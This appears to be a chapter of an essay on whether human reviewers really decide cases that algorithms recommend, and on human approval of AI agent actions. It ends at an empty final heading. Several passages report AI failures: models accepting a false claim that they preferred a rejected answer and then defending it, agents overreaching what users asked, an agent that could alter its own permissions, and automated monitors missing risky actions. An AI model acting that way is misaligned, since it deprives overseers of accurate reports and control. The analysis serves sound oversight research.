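A good test record makes it reasonable to believe that A decided the claimant's case, and a bad one gives the claimant good reason to doubt it. For stronger evidence, the office needs to show something A did with this file, such as entering a decision before the recommendation appeared.

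## Written reasons as evidence of a decision

Many systems prompt the reviewer to type a reason with each decision. Suppose a man applies for benefits in March, when the income limit is £1,200 a month, and his payslip shows £1,450. The software recommends a refusal and displays "income too high". The officer approves the refusal and, when prompted for a reason, types "Income above limit".

The written reason seems to record what the click left out, and it is both true and a good reason to refuse him. But she could have typed it without opening the payslip, because the software had already shown that reason on her screen. Even if she wants to be honest, she may not know what led her to approve the refusal.

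### What people know about their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether position had affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

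Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain such a judgment by working out what would plausibly have caused it, not by observing the process behind it. In another of their studies, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them without a passage about a baby's filthy crib. Leaving out the passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact. Yet 86% of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact, and those who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect.

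On this theory, people report their reasons accurately when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. An income above the limit is a very plausible cause of a refusal, so an officer who refused the man because of his payslip would say so. But an officer who followed the recommendation and later assumed that the income had convinced her would give the same reason.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics about introspection confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might know that she compared the stockings and liked the last pair best, without knowing that its position made her like it. This seems a fair defence of the shopper, but it helps an investigator less. If the recommendation made an officer read an ambiguous payslip less generously, she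 could describe her reading accurately and still leave out the recommendation's influence on it.

There is also good evidence that people know more about their own reasons than Nisbett and Wilson thought. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Observers who saw all the same choices, and earned a bonus for accuracy, described the weights less accurately than the choosers did, so the choosers probably weren't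 just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no measured trait explained why. Participants also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. They described a general policy over 100 choices, which is easier to check than a reason for refusing one claimant. An officer might report her usual policy correctly but be wrong about how she decided a case on the afternoon when she was on the phone.

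### Defending a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to check people's explanations of single choices. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps, and at most 26% by any measure. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

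Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some participants cited features that only the swapped-in face had, so those features can't have been the reason for their original choice. A few described the face they had originally picked, for instance by praising her smile when the woman in the photograph now in front of them looked solemn.

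A reviewer's work is closer to the task in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). Fifty people compared pairs of AI-written answers and picked the better one, as paid annotators do when companies train AI models. On a fifth of the trials, the next page showed the rejected answer as their choice, with a request to justify it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an answer that connected the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. Shown the other answer, which included the claim that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

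Detection rates vary a good deal between experiments. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants noticed 40.5% of the changes. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants noticed 18.9% of the changes immediately and 60.9% at some point.

The main recent criticism is that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, swapped photographs on a computer while measuring the pupils of 41 participants. The participants objected to 56% of the swaps at once, and the total rose to 92% with those they picked out afterwards. Their pupils widened even at swaps they hadn't mentioned, which suggests surprise. Of the ten people who never objected during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said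 they had gone along and given reasons for choosing them. The evidence was weaker in a second experiment with faces, where participants could later identify only 29% of the swaps they had let pass.

If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know their own choices better than the original experiments suggested. But that wouldn't make a written reason more trustworthy, because someone who knowingly explains a choice she didn't make is still giving a reason she didn't act on. An employee also has more to lose by objecting than a laboratory volunteer does.

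This shows that people can give a fluent, confident and detailed explanation for a choice they never made, though it doesn't show that they usually invent their reasons. If the man appeals in June and the officer's manager asks why she refused him, she will open the file, see "refused" beside a payslip for £1,450, and have no trouble explaining the refusal.

### What reviewers write in the box

Asking for reasons can improve decisions even when the reasons are poor. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave university students eight AI suggestions for revising a proposal they had written. Four were sound, and four contained deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click. The other also had to write a reason for each decision.

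| | Click only (65 students) | Click and reason (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The share of sound suggestions accepted and the share of flawed ones rejected add up to 116% in the first group and 145% in the second. As with Priya's two ratios, arbitrary decisions would give about 100%, so the students who wrote reasons were much better at telling good suggestions from bad. Requiring a separate click for each suggestion seems to have achieved little, because 32% of a third group accepted the whole list at once when they had that option. Tao and colleagues can't tell whether the writing helped or just the extra time it took. In addition, half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a real tool would produce.

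An investigator would learn very little from many of the reasons. Students who accepted a flawed suggestion often wrote something like "worth adding", or repeated the benefits described in the AI's output. Some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion they rejected. Other reasons were more revealing. Among the students who rejected the invented theory, 18 wrote only that it didn't fit their argument, and just 14 mentioned that it might be false. With only a log, an investigator would have counted everyone who rejected the theory as catching the error.

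A reason that comes after the click can still be part of a real decision. Suppose the officer clicks "approve" and opens the payslip only because she needs something to put in the box. If finding an income of £900 would have made her go back and reject the refusal, then filling in the box was her review, and she decided the claim. She did not decide it if she would have typed "Income above limit" whatever the payslip showed.

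Offices often have a practical reason to require explanations only for overrides. If an officer decides 1,000 cases a month and each explanation takes two minutes, explaining 20 overrides takes 40 minutes, while explaining every decision would take 33 hours. But an officer who is unsure can then save two minutes by agreeing with the system, and the office gets no reasons for the 980 decisions where she agreed, which people are most likely to suspect of rubber-stamping. The office could instead ask for a reason in one case out of 20, chosen at random whether or not she agrees. That would take an hour and 40 minutes a month, and agreeing would no longer save time. The request should appear only after she has recorded her decision, because otherwise she could save her effort for the cases she has to explain.

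### When the software drafts the reason

Software that recommends a refusal can also write the explanation for it. Nevada has adopted roughly this kind of system for unemployment benefit appeals. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), a Google system compares transcripts of Zoom hearings with relevant cases and the law, then recommends a decision for a human referee to verify. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* adds that the system supplies its own analysis, and that officials expected it to cut the time needed to write a determination from several hours to five minutes in some cases. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that disappointing accuracy delayed the launch.

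A referee who spends several hours writing a determination has to sort through the evidence and find the relevant law, so the finished text is fairly good evidence that she did. If she gets a draft and signs it five minutes later, the same text is evidence of very little. She may have decided the case herself, especially if she ran the hearing and had made up her mind before she saw the draft. The text wouldn't show this, but a short note of her decision written at the end of the hearing would.

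There seems to be little direct evidence yet on how carefully officials check reasons that software has drafted for them. The students who echoed the AI's rationale are a bad sign, although they at least wrote their own sentences. A good draft is no reassurance either, because a language model can argue for either outcome. Wu also told 15 models that they had preferred an answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected this, but the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 called one answer "unhelpful and repetitive", then defended it as "focused, clear, and relevant" after being told it had preferred that answer. Newer models may be better at correcting such mistakes, but they can presumably write persuasive reasons for refusing or granting the same claim on request.

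An office that uses AI-drafted reasons should keep the original draft with the signed version. If the referee added that the claimant said at the hearing that his overtime was regular, she was evidently thinking about his case. If she changed nothing, the draft may have been excellent, or she may not have read it, so the signed reasons are no better evidence that she decided than a click to approve.

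A referee asked how much of her decision was the AI's might honestly understate it. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, describes how academics can do this by treating the AI's early contributions as scaffolding that they later replaced, or by comparing themselves with an imaginary colleague who accepts everything. A referee who rewrote two paragraphs might likewise feel that the decision was hers, even though the software had picked the outcome. Loi argues for this effect but does not measure it, and recommends keeping a detailed record of the process. AI models also drafted the record for Loi's own paper, under Loi's direction, so the problem can extend to the record itself.

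### Owning a decision afterwards

Some philosophers would base responsibility on answerability rather than on causes. On their account, a person is responsible for a decision if she can properly be asked to justify it. If she sincerely defends it, listens to objections and accepts the consequences of being wrong, she takes responsibility for it, whatever originally caused her to click.

This view has a lot of merit. Suppose the man appeals in June, and the officer reads his file properly for the first time. She explains that he earned £250 over the limit, asks whether the payslip is wrong, and is ready to reverse the refusal if it is. He may care more about this than about what she thought in March. He is certainly better off than he would be with an officer who thought hard about his claim in March but now refuses to discuss it.

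The defence must also be able to change something. In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper about control over the companies that build advanced AI, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that a record provides answerability but not accountability unless it can lead to a correction, a remedy or, where warranted, a sanction. They also warn that an objection recorded after the decision shows only that somebody heard it, not that it could have affected the result.

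Even a full and sincere defence doesn't show that the officer made the decision in March. Suppose she left in May and a colleague took over her cases. The colleague could study the file, defend the refusal and stand ready to reverse it. He would be taking responsibility for a decision he hadn't made. The same is true of an officer who clicked without reading in March and defends the refusal in June. If she reviews the claim properly on appeal and decides to uphold the refusal, the office can truthfully record a human decision from June. But if the refusal had been wrong, the man would have gone three months without money even though no human had decided to refuse his claim.

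Defending the refusal might also convince the officer that she had always believed in it, so her sincerity in June is weak evidence of what she thought in March. Wu cites earlier experiments that found similar effects. People who had accepted a swapped face preferred it in later choices, and secretly reversing people's political answers changed how they intended to vote.

### Reasons that an investigator can check

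The office would learn more if it asked the officer for her reason before showing her the recommendation, so that she couldn't simply repeat it. In the man's case she might write: "Refuse. £1,450 in March, £250 over, all regular pay." If the figure wasn't already on her screen, she must have got it from his payslip. "Income above limit" would be weaker evidence because it could describe hundreds of other claimants.

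It could then ask her what fact would have changed the outcome. Suppose she answers that she would have granted the claim if at least £250 of the money had been back pay, because the rules count back pay towards earlier months. The log can't show whether she would have, and she may be wrong. The students who hadn't read about the filthy crib readily predicted how it would have affected them, but they were wrong.

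Her other cases can test whether she applies the rule she gave as her reason. Suppose the software wrongly counts back pay as current income, and over the next six months it recommends refusing 14 people who qualify once the back pay is left out. If she rejects 12 of those refusals and accepts nearly all the other refusals for excess income, she is applying the rule. If she accepts 13 of the 14, she isn't applying it, though she may know it. The test has to include cases like these, where her rule and the software's recommendation lead to different decisions.

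The question might also have changed her habits. After writing about back pay in March, she may have started looking for it in April, just as having to give reasons made the students more selective. The investigator should therefore check similar claims from before March. If she was already catching back pay then, and her note on this man's claim contains a figure she could have found only in his payslip, the investigator can reasonably conclude that she refused him because of what he earned and would have paid him if the payslip had been different.

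## Approving the actions of AI agents

The officers in the earlier examples each considered one recommendation about one claimant. An AI agent is instead given a goal. It plans a series of steps and uses software tools to carry them out, such as searching records, writing to claimants and updating files. Many agents pause before some steps and ask a person to approve them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In those sessions, each instruction from a person led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

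### Four reasonable steps

Suppose a benefits officer has 300 unfinished claims, each with a document missing. She asks an agent to clear them by the end of the month, and it requests her approval four times:

1. Write to all 300 claimants with a list of what is missing.
2. Use email, because letters take a week to arrive.
3. Give people 14 days to reply, which is the office's usual deadline.
4. Close the 60 claims whose owners haven't replied, as the rules allow.

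She thinks about each request and approves it. But 35 of the 60 people never got the email, because the office had an old address for them. If somebody had asked her at the start whether to close the claims of people the office couldn't reach, she would have refused.

The approver would have rejected a two-day deadline, so she wasn't rubber-stamping. Email was a sensible choice if someone followed up by post, and closing the claims was sensible if the claimants had ignored a request. The harm came only from combining these steps. The fourth prompt didn't mention the emails that had bounced, and an approval is evidence only about what the approver could see. Although she made four decisions, nobody decided that 35 people should lose their claims because of an old email address.

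Sometimes no single action by an agent reveals a problem. Baum and colleagues imagine a research leader whose agent handles her correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary or a minor topic. Over a week, though, most of the people it turns away are her own students, who tend to ask at short notice. She cares about supervising them and would reject this pattern, even though she could have approved every refusal. Checking each message would defeat the purpose of an agent that handles dozens an hour, and a review of the week's refusals may come too late for the students.

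Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it helps to show reviewers more. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, six of which would have broken a restriction that the user had set at the start. Two-thirds of the violations were recognisable only in light of earlier steps. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

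| What the reviewer saw | Violating requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers with more information clearly made better decisions. The evidence that spelling out the combined effect improved on showing the full log is weaker, because the plausible range for the difference runs from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers with either display approved 7 out of 30.

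Systems in use mostly rely on prompts like those in the first two rows. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), requests to approve a whole plan are among the most informative, but requests to approve a single command are far more common and the least informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that these prompts show the command but not its effect on the user's files.

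### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Like any override rate, this means little by itself, since most commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is more informative. A rejected plan isn't necessarily bad, since the user may just want something different, but users evidently have opinions about plans that they rarely express about single commands.

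Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the testers' decisions to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands.

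Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Even so, people reading the prompts would surely have rejected more than one in 20 clearly dangerous commands. The comparison is also weak evidence about careful reviewers. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and the company acknowledged that someone who checks every action carefully might be worse off with it.

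*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change at OpenAI, where a separate agent can now approve or deny actions that users previously had to approve. An investigator who finds "approved" in an agent's log should therefore first check whether a person or a model approved the action.

### Does practice help?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who uses an agent must finish her own work and also check the agent's, which arrives faster than she can read it. She starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. As she does less of the underlying work herself, she loses the skill she needs to notice mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as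 an irony of automation, because the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most.

Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and train their systems on them. If tired people approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, the systems will learn to produce more of it, and careful review will become even rarer.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits their account of attention, at least within a session. Their evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes largely from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and they present the training loop only as a possibility. To the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did when they learned how far to trust search engines, they reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions.

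There is some evidence that people change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be giving up approving each action while staying ready to stop the agent, which Anthropic regards as a sign of active monitoring.

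An interruption that corrects an agent is good evidence that someone was judging its work at that moment, but an hour without interruptions is not evidence that anyone was watching. When Claude classified the reasons people interrupted it, it attributed 32% of interruptions to missing context or corrections, but 17% to Claude being slow, stuck or excessive. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who watched an agent and interrupted when necessary reviewed its approval requests less closely, and only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time.

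### Rules set in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that people do more of their overseeing before the agent starts. The person in charge, whom they call the principal, writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. For the 300 unfinished claims, the officer's might include:

- **Purposes:** Finish the claims, but put paying people who qualify ahead of meeting the deadline.
- **Boundaries:** Write to claimants as needed, but never close a claim.
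- **Considerations:** Some claimants move often or have no internet access.
- **Escalation triggers:** Stop and ask if more than ten emails bounce.

The agent then works without asking about each step. Afterwards, the officer inspects what it did and revises the agenda. She might discover that most of the people who didn't reply speak little English, and add a rule about translation. After seeing a week of refusals, the research leader might realise that she wants her students to come first. Baum and colleagues call this cycle a spiral, because each round should improve the rules. They still want a person to approve some actions, and the escalation triggers determine when the agent must ask.

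They connect the proposal to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between near and distant reasons. An approval prompt concerns a near reason, such as whether to send this email now. The agenda sets out distant ones, including the principal's plans, values and job duties, in a form the agent can follow.

Baum and colleagues also reply to Veluwenkamp's worry that a system's response to reasons can't identify who is responsible if everybody shares those reasons. The research leader has a duty to supervise her students that a stranger doesn't have, so an agent that follows her agenda follows reasons specific to her role. This is a good way to find out who should answer for the agent, but it can't establish that she made a judgment. A successor would inherit the same duties, and perhaps the same agenda, before making any judgment of his own.

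### Answering without fault

Baum and colleagues hold that the officer must answer for harm the agent does to a claimant even if she wrote a sensible agenda and inspected the results every week, and nobody could have foreseen the harm. They rely on Kiener's concept of *strict moral answerability*. The word "strict" comes from offences that require no intention or negligence.

Answering in this sense means giving the people affected an explanation, and it does not imply blame. The officer might justify what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or she might offer an excuse, such as a gap in her rules that she couldn't reasonably have known about. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. The claimant is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did.

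The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment. On his view, if the officer had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against this particular harm, she has no policy to reconsider and nothing to answer for. Kiener replies that even if she had no chance to prevent this harm when it happened, she had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of this type, and taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against those harms.

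Kiener's reply seems right about answerability, since an explanation is little to ask of an official who set an agent to work on people's claims. Shoemaker's condition is too strict for answerability, but it is close to what we need to know if the claimant asks whether the official decided his case.

### How the rules can fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four types of failure, which the officer's agent could illustrate like this:

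| Failure | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The officer forgets that some people have no email. | The officer |
| Translation | The software reduces "give priority to hardship" to a search for the word "hardship". | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent closes claims although the agenda forbids it. | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the results with the agenda. | The officer, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

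The officer and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm, because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's.

The paper also considers the objection that documented rules and regular inspections can create an illusion of control. It acknowledges that its framework makes this illusion easier to detect but doesn't prevent it. Another objection concerns luck, since two officers might write equally careful rules and only one of them might face a case that her rules don't cover. Both are answerable for their agents, but the unlucky one may have to offer an excuse where the other can offer a justification.

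In practice, the officer needs time to inspect and revise, her employer may dictate some of the rules, and claimants need the standing and resources to challenge the results. The account of responsibility also covers only one principal, whereas in a real benefits office the officer, her manager and the supplier might all set rules. Baum and colleagues suspect that today's agents don't meet their conditions. If so, they think high-risk uses should wait.

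*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance. Those rules were "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

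The people who set rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. When the agent asked, they often agreed, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment doesn't show why people with rules approved more. The participants also couldn't revise their rules after seeing the results, a step central to Baum and colleagues' proposal. But the experiment does show that writing a rule doesn't necessarily settle a question.

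### What this rescues

Suppose the officer's agent handles 1,000 claims a month and refers 40 to her. If she judges those 40 properly, she decides them. Some of the other 960 fall under a rule that leaves the agent nothing to judge, such as "never close a claim". She has decided that those claims stay open, much as the owner of Wood's thermostat decided on 72°F. But if the agent has to judge whether a claimant made "reasonable efforts" to find work, no human decides that claim.

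Baum and colleagues describe delegation to a busy agent as giving up control over particular actions, and they assess the principal by whether her agenda was adequate to her role. Such delegation can preserve meaningful human control over the system and somebody's responsibility for it. An office that adopts the proposal can truthfully tell a claimant that the officer set the terms and will answer for the result, but it would have to stop claiming that she decided each case.

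In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, a classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session. It attributed about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, to the person, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. The classifier was an AI model reading transcripts, so it could detect who had stated a choice but not how much thought was behind it. Leaving the details to an agent can have serious consequences even when people make the important decisions. Using email instead of post would probably count as execution, and 35 people lost their claims because of it.

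### Records of a considered rule

If an office relies on rules, an investigator should ask whether anyone judged them. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) recommends recording an agent's objectives, constraints, permissions and policies when it starts, then its actions and any approvals or overrides. Such a log would show which rules were in force when the agent dealt with a claim, but not whether the officer had weighed them or accepted the supplier's defaults.

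Users sometimes create a rule to get rid of a prompt. OpenAI's *running codex safely* explains that users of its coding agent can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session, so one click can create a rule. In Anthropic's August figures, 62% of users had switched off permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Those clicks are poor evidence that the user considered what the rule would permit.

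An approval rule is stronger evidence that someone considered what could go wrong if the record also explains why the rule was adopted and how it changed. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing tasks in which agents can edit files in a user's project folders without asking but need approval for changes elsewhere in the user's home directory. The paper explains that an agent could otherwise alter its own permissions, and that the developers refined the policy after trying the system out.

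The benefits office could keep similar records, including the officer's drafts, the alternatives she rejected and the results of testing her rules on old claims before the agent processed new ones. Her inspection notes should identify the cases that led her to change a rule, or to consider a change and decide against it. The office should also record which rules came from her manager or the supplier, since she may have had no say in them.

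The office could even test the officer by having a colleague prepare a fictional month of results before an inspection, in which every action follows the rules but people in hospital keep missing the deadline for documents. If she notices and rewrites the deadline, her rules respond to what happens to claimants. If she signs off the month unchanged, the office has reason to doubt that she is judging the rules any more than she judges the individual claims.

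## What the law accepts as human involvement

Suppose a claimant goes to court because he believes that software alone refused his claim. The benefits office produces the officer's approval and insists that she made the decision. The judge has to make a finding on the evidence the two sides bring. If neither side can establish what the officer did, the office will usually lose under European data protection law.

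### Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still insist on human intervention and contest the decision.

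An office covered by the GDPR could therefore automate its refusals openly if a law allowed it. Without such a law, the office has a strong reason to say that a human decided, because the word "solely" seems to mean that any human contribution exempts a decision from the prohibition. On a literal reading, the officer's click would be enough, even if she never opened the file.

According to EU guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR "by fabricating human involvement", and its oversight of a decision must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The guidelines leave "meaningful" largely undefined, so the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) tried to fill in the details in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft that covers the reviewer, the design of the software, the working process and the way the organisation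 is run.

Under the guidelines, a reviewer must consider everything relevant to the decision, which can include facts the software never received. In one of the Dutch examples, software flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. The reviewer must also be able to act on what she finds. In another example, a manager sees at once that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has told the manager how to change anything in the system.

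The draft also suggests ways to check whether reviews are real. An organisation can count how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output, as a starting point for further investigation. It can add misleading data to the queue, like the planted cases described earlier, or have reviewers decide some cases without the algorithm. It can also mix randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm has flagged, so that reviewers can't assume everyone they see is suspicious. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens announced the final guidance in July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), according to which human intervention should contribute meaningfully to the decision and not be only symbolic.

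This guidance matters largely because the organisation bears the burden of proof. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation must process personal data lawfully and be able to demonstrate that it does. This seems fair, since a claimant can't see what happened on the officer's screen. But it means that a legal finding can differ from what happened. An employer could lose a case because its officer left no record of her work, even though she read the file and judged it for herself.

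### When the score is the decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), first ruled on Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

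If SCHUFA was right, nobody had to explain the score to OQ. The German court that referred the case pointed out that SCHUFA would have no duty to explain an automated decision it hadn't made, and that the lender didn't have the information to explain the score.

The CJEU held that SCHUFA's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. The score then falls under Article 22 even if someone at the bank takes the final step. The important evidence was about how lenders behave. *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, quotes the finding that a low score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU relied on the referring court's description of this practice, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains.

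This test of whether a human decided has the same weakness as any other agreement rate, since Officer A also follows almost every recommendation to refuse. But she can tell when the software is wrong because she has the payslips. A lender that doesn't know what went into a score is much less able to question it. An office that relies on a score it can't examine should expect a court to look for the decision at an earlier stage, just as an investigator of Cigna's denials would look at who wrote the list.

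### The team in Kraków

Eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, an appeal court in Amsterdam assessed Uber's claim that people had reviewed its decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers, who lost their income from the platform, had asked for information about these decisions and argued that software alone had made them.

The district court had sided with Uber. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, Uber explained that its software flagged possible fraud and that a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience. Two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. Based on this explanation, the court found that there had been "meaningful human intervention".

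Uber told the appeal court that members of its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the ruling, Uber did not show that this was much more than a symbolic act. Nobody had given the drivers a hearing, and the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and based its final decision on the conversation.

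WageIndicator then says the court found meaningful human intervention, which contradicts its own account of the reasoning. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports instead that the court found the decisions to be solely automated. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) also treats the dismissals as automated, and adds that in October the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the April ruling.

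The two courts reached opposite conclusions about what seems to be the same team. The first accepted a description of the procedure, which Uber could have given even if its staff had approved every flag without examining it. The second looked for signs that a review had ever changed an outcome, which is closer to the philosophical standard. Still, talking to the driver isn't the only way to judge a case. An employee in Kraków could have concluded from the route alone that a suspicious detour was genuine. But Uber was in the best position to prove that its staff did this, for instance by showing how many flags they had dismissed.

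On the same day, the court ruled on a request from drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, who wanted to see the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" that Ola used and to learn how it allocated journeys. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, one disputed question was whether the decisions had legal or similarly significant consequences for the drivers. This is a separate condition of Article 22, so a company that can't show any human involvement may still argue that the decision wasn't important enough for the article to apply.

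### The 2026 fine

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for related practices. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, summarises the decision in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about this.

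The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The fine is therefore little help in telling a real review from a token one. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) quotes Monique Verdier, the Dutch regulator's deputy chair, as saying that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", although under the regulator's own guidance a look would not have been enough.

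Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says its policies include human reviews, according to Newsbeast's *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς*, a Greek news report. It also says that only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. If that is right, there were few enough of these cases for Uber to go through each one and show what a reviewer did.

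PPC Land reports that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, even those a human could have made. An office that met the conditions would have less reason to claim that its officers decide every case.

### Presence and effectiveness

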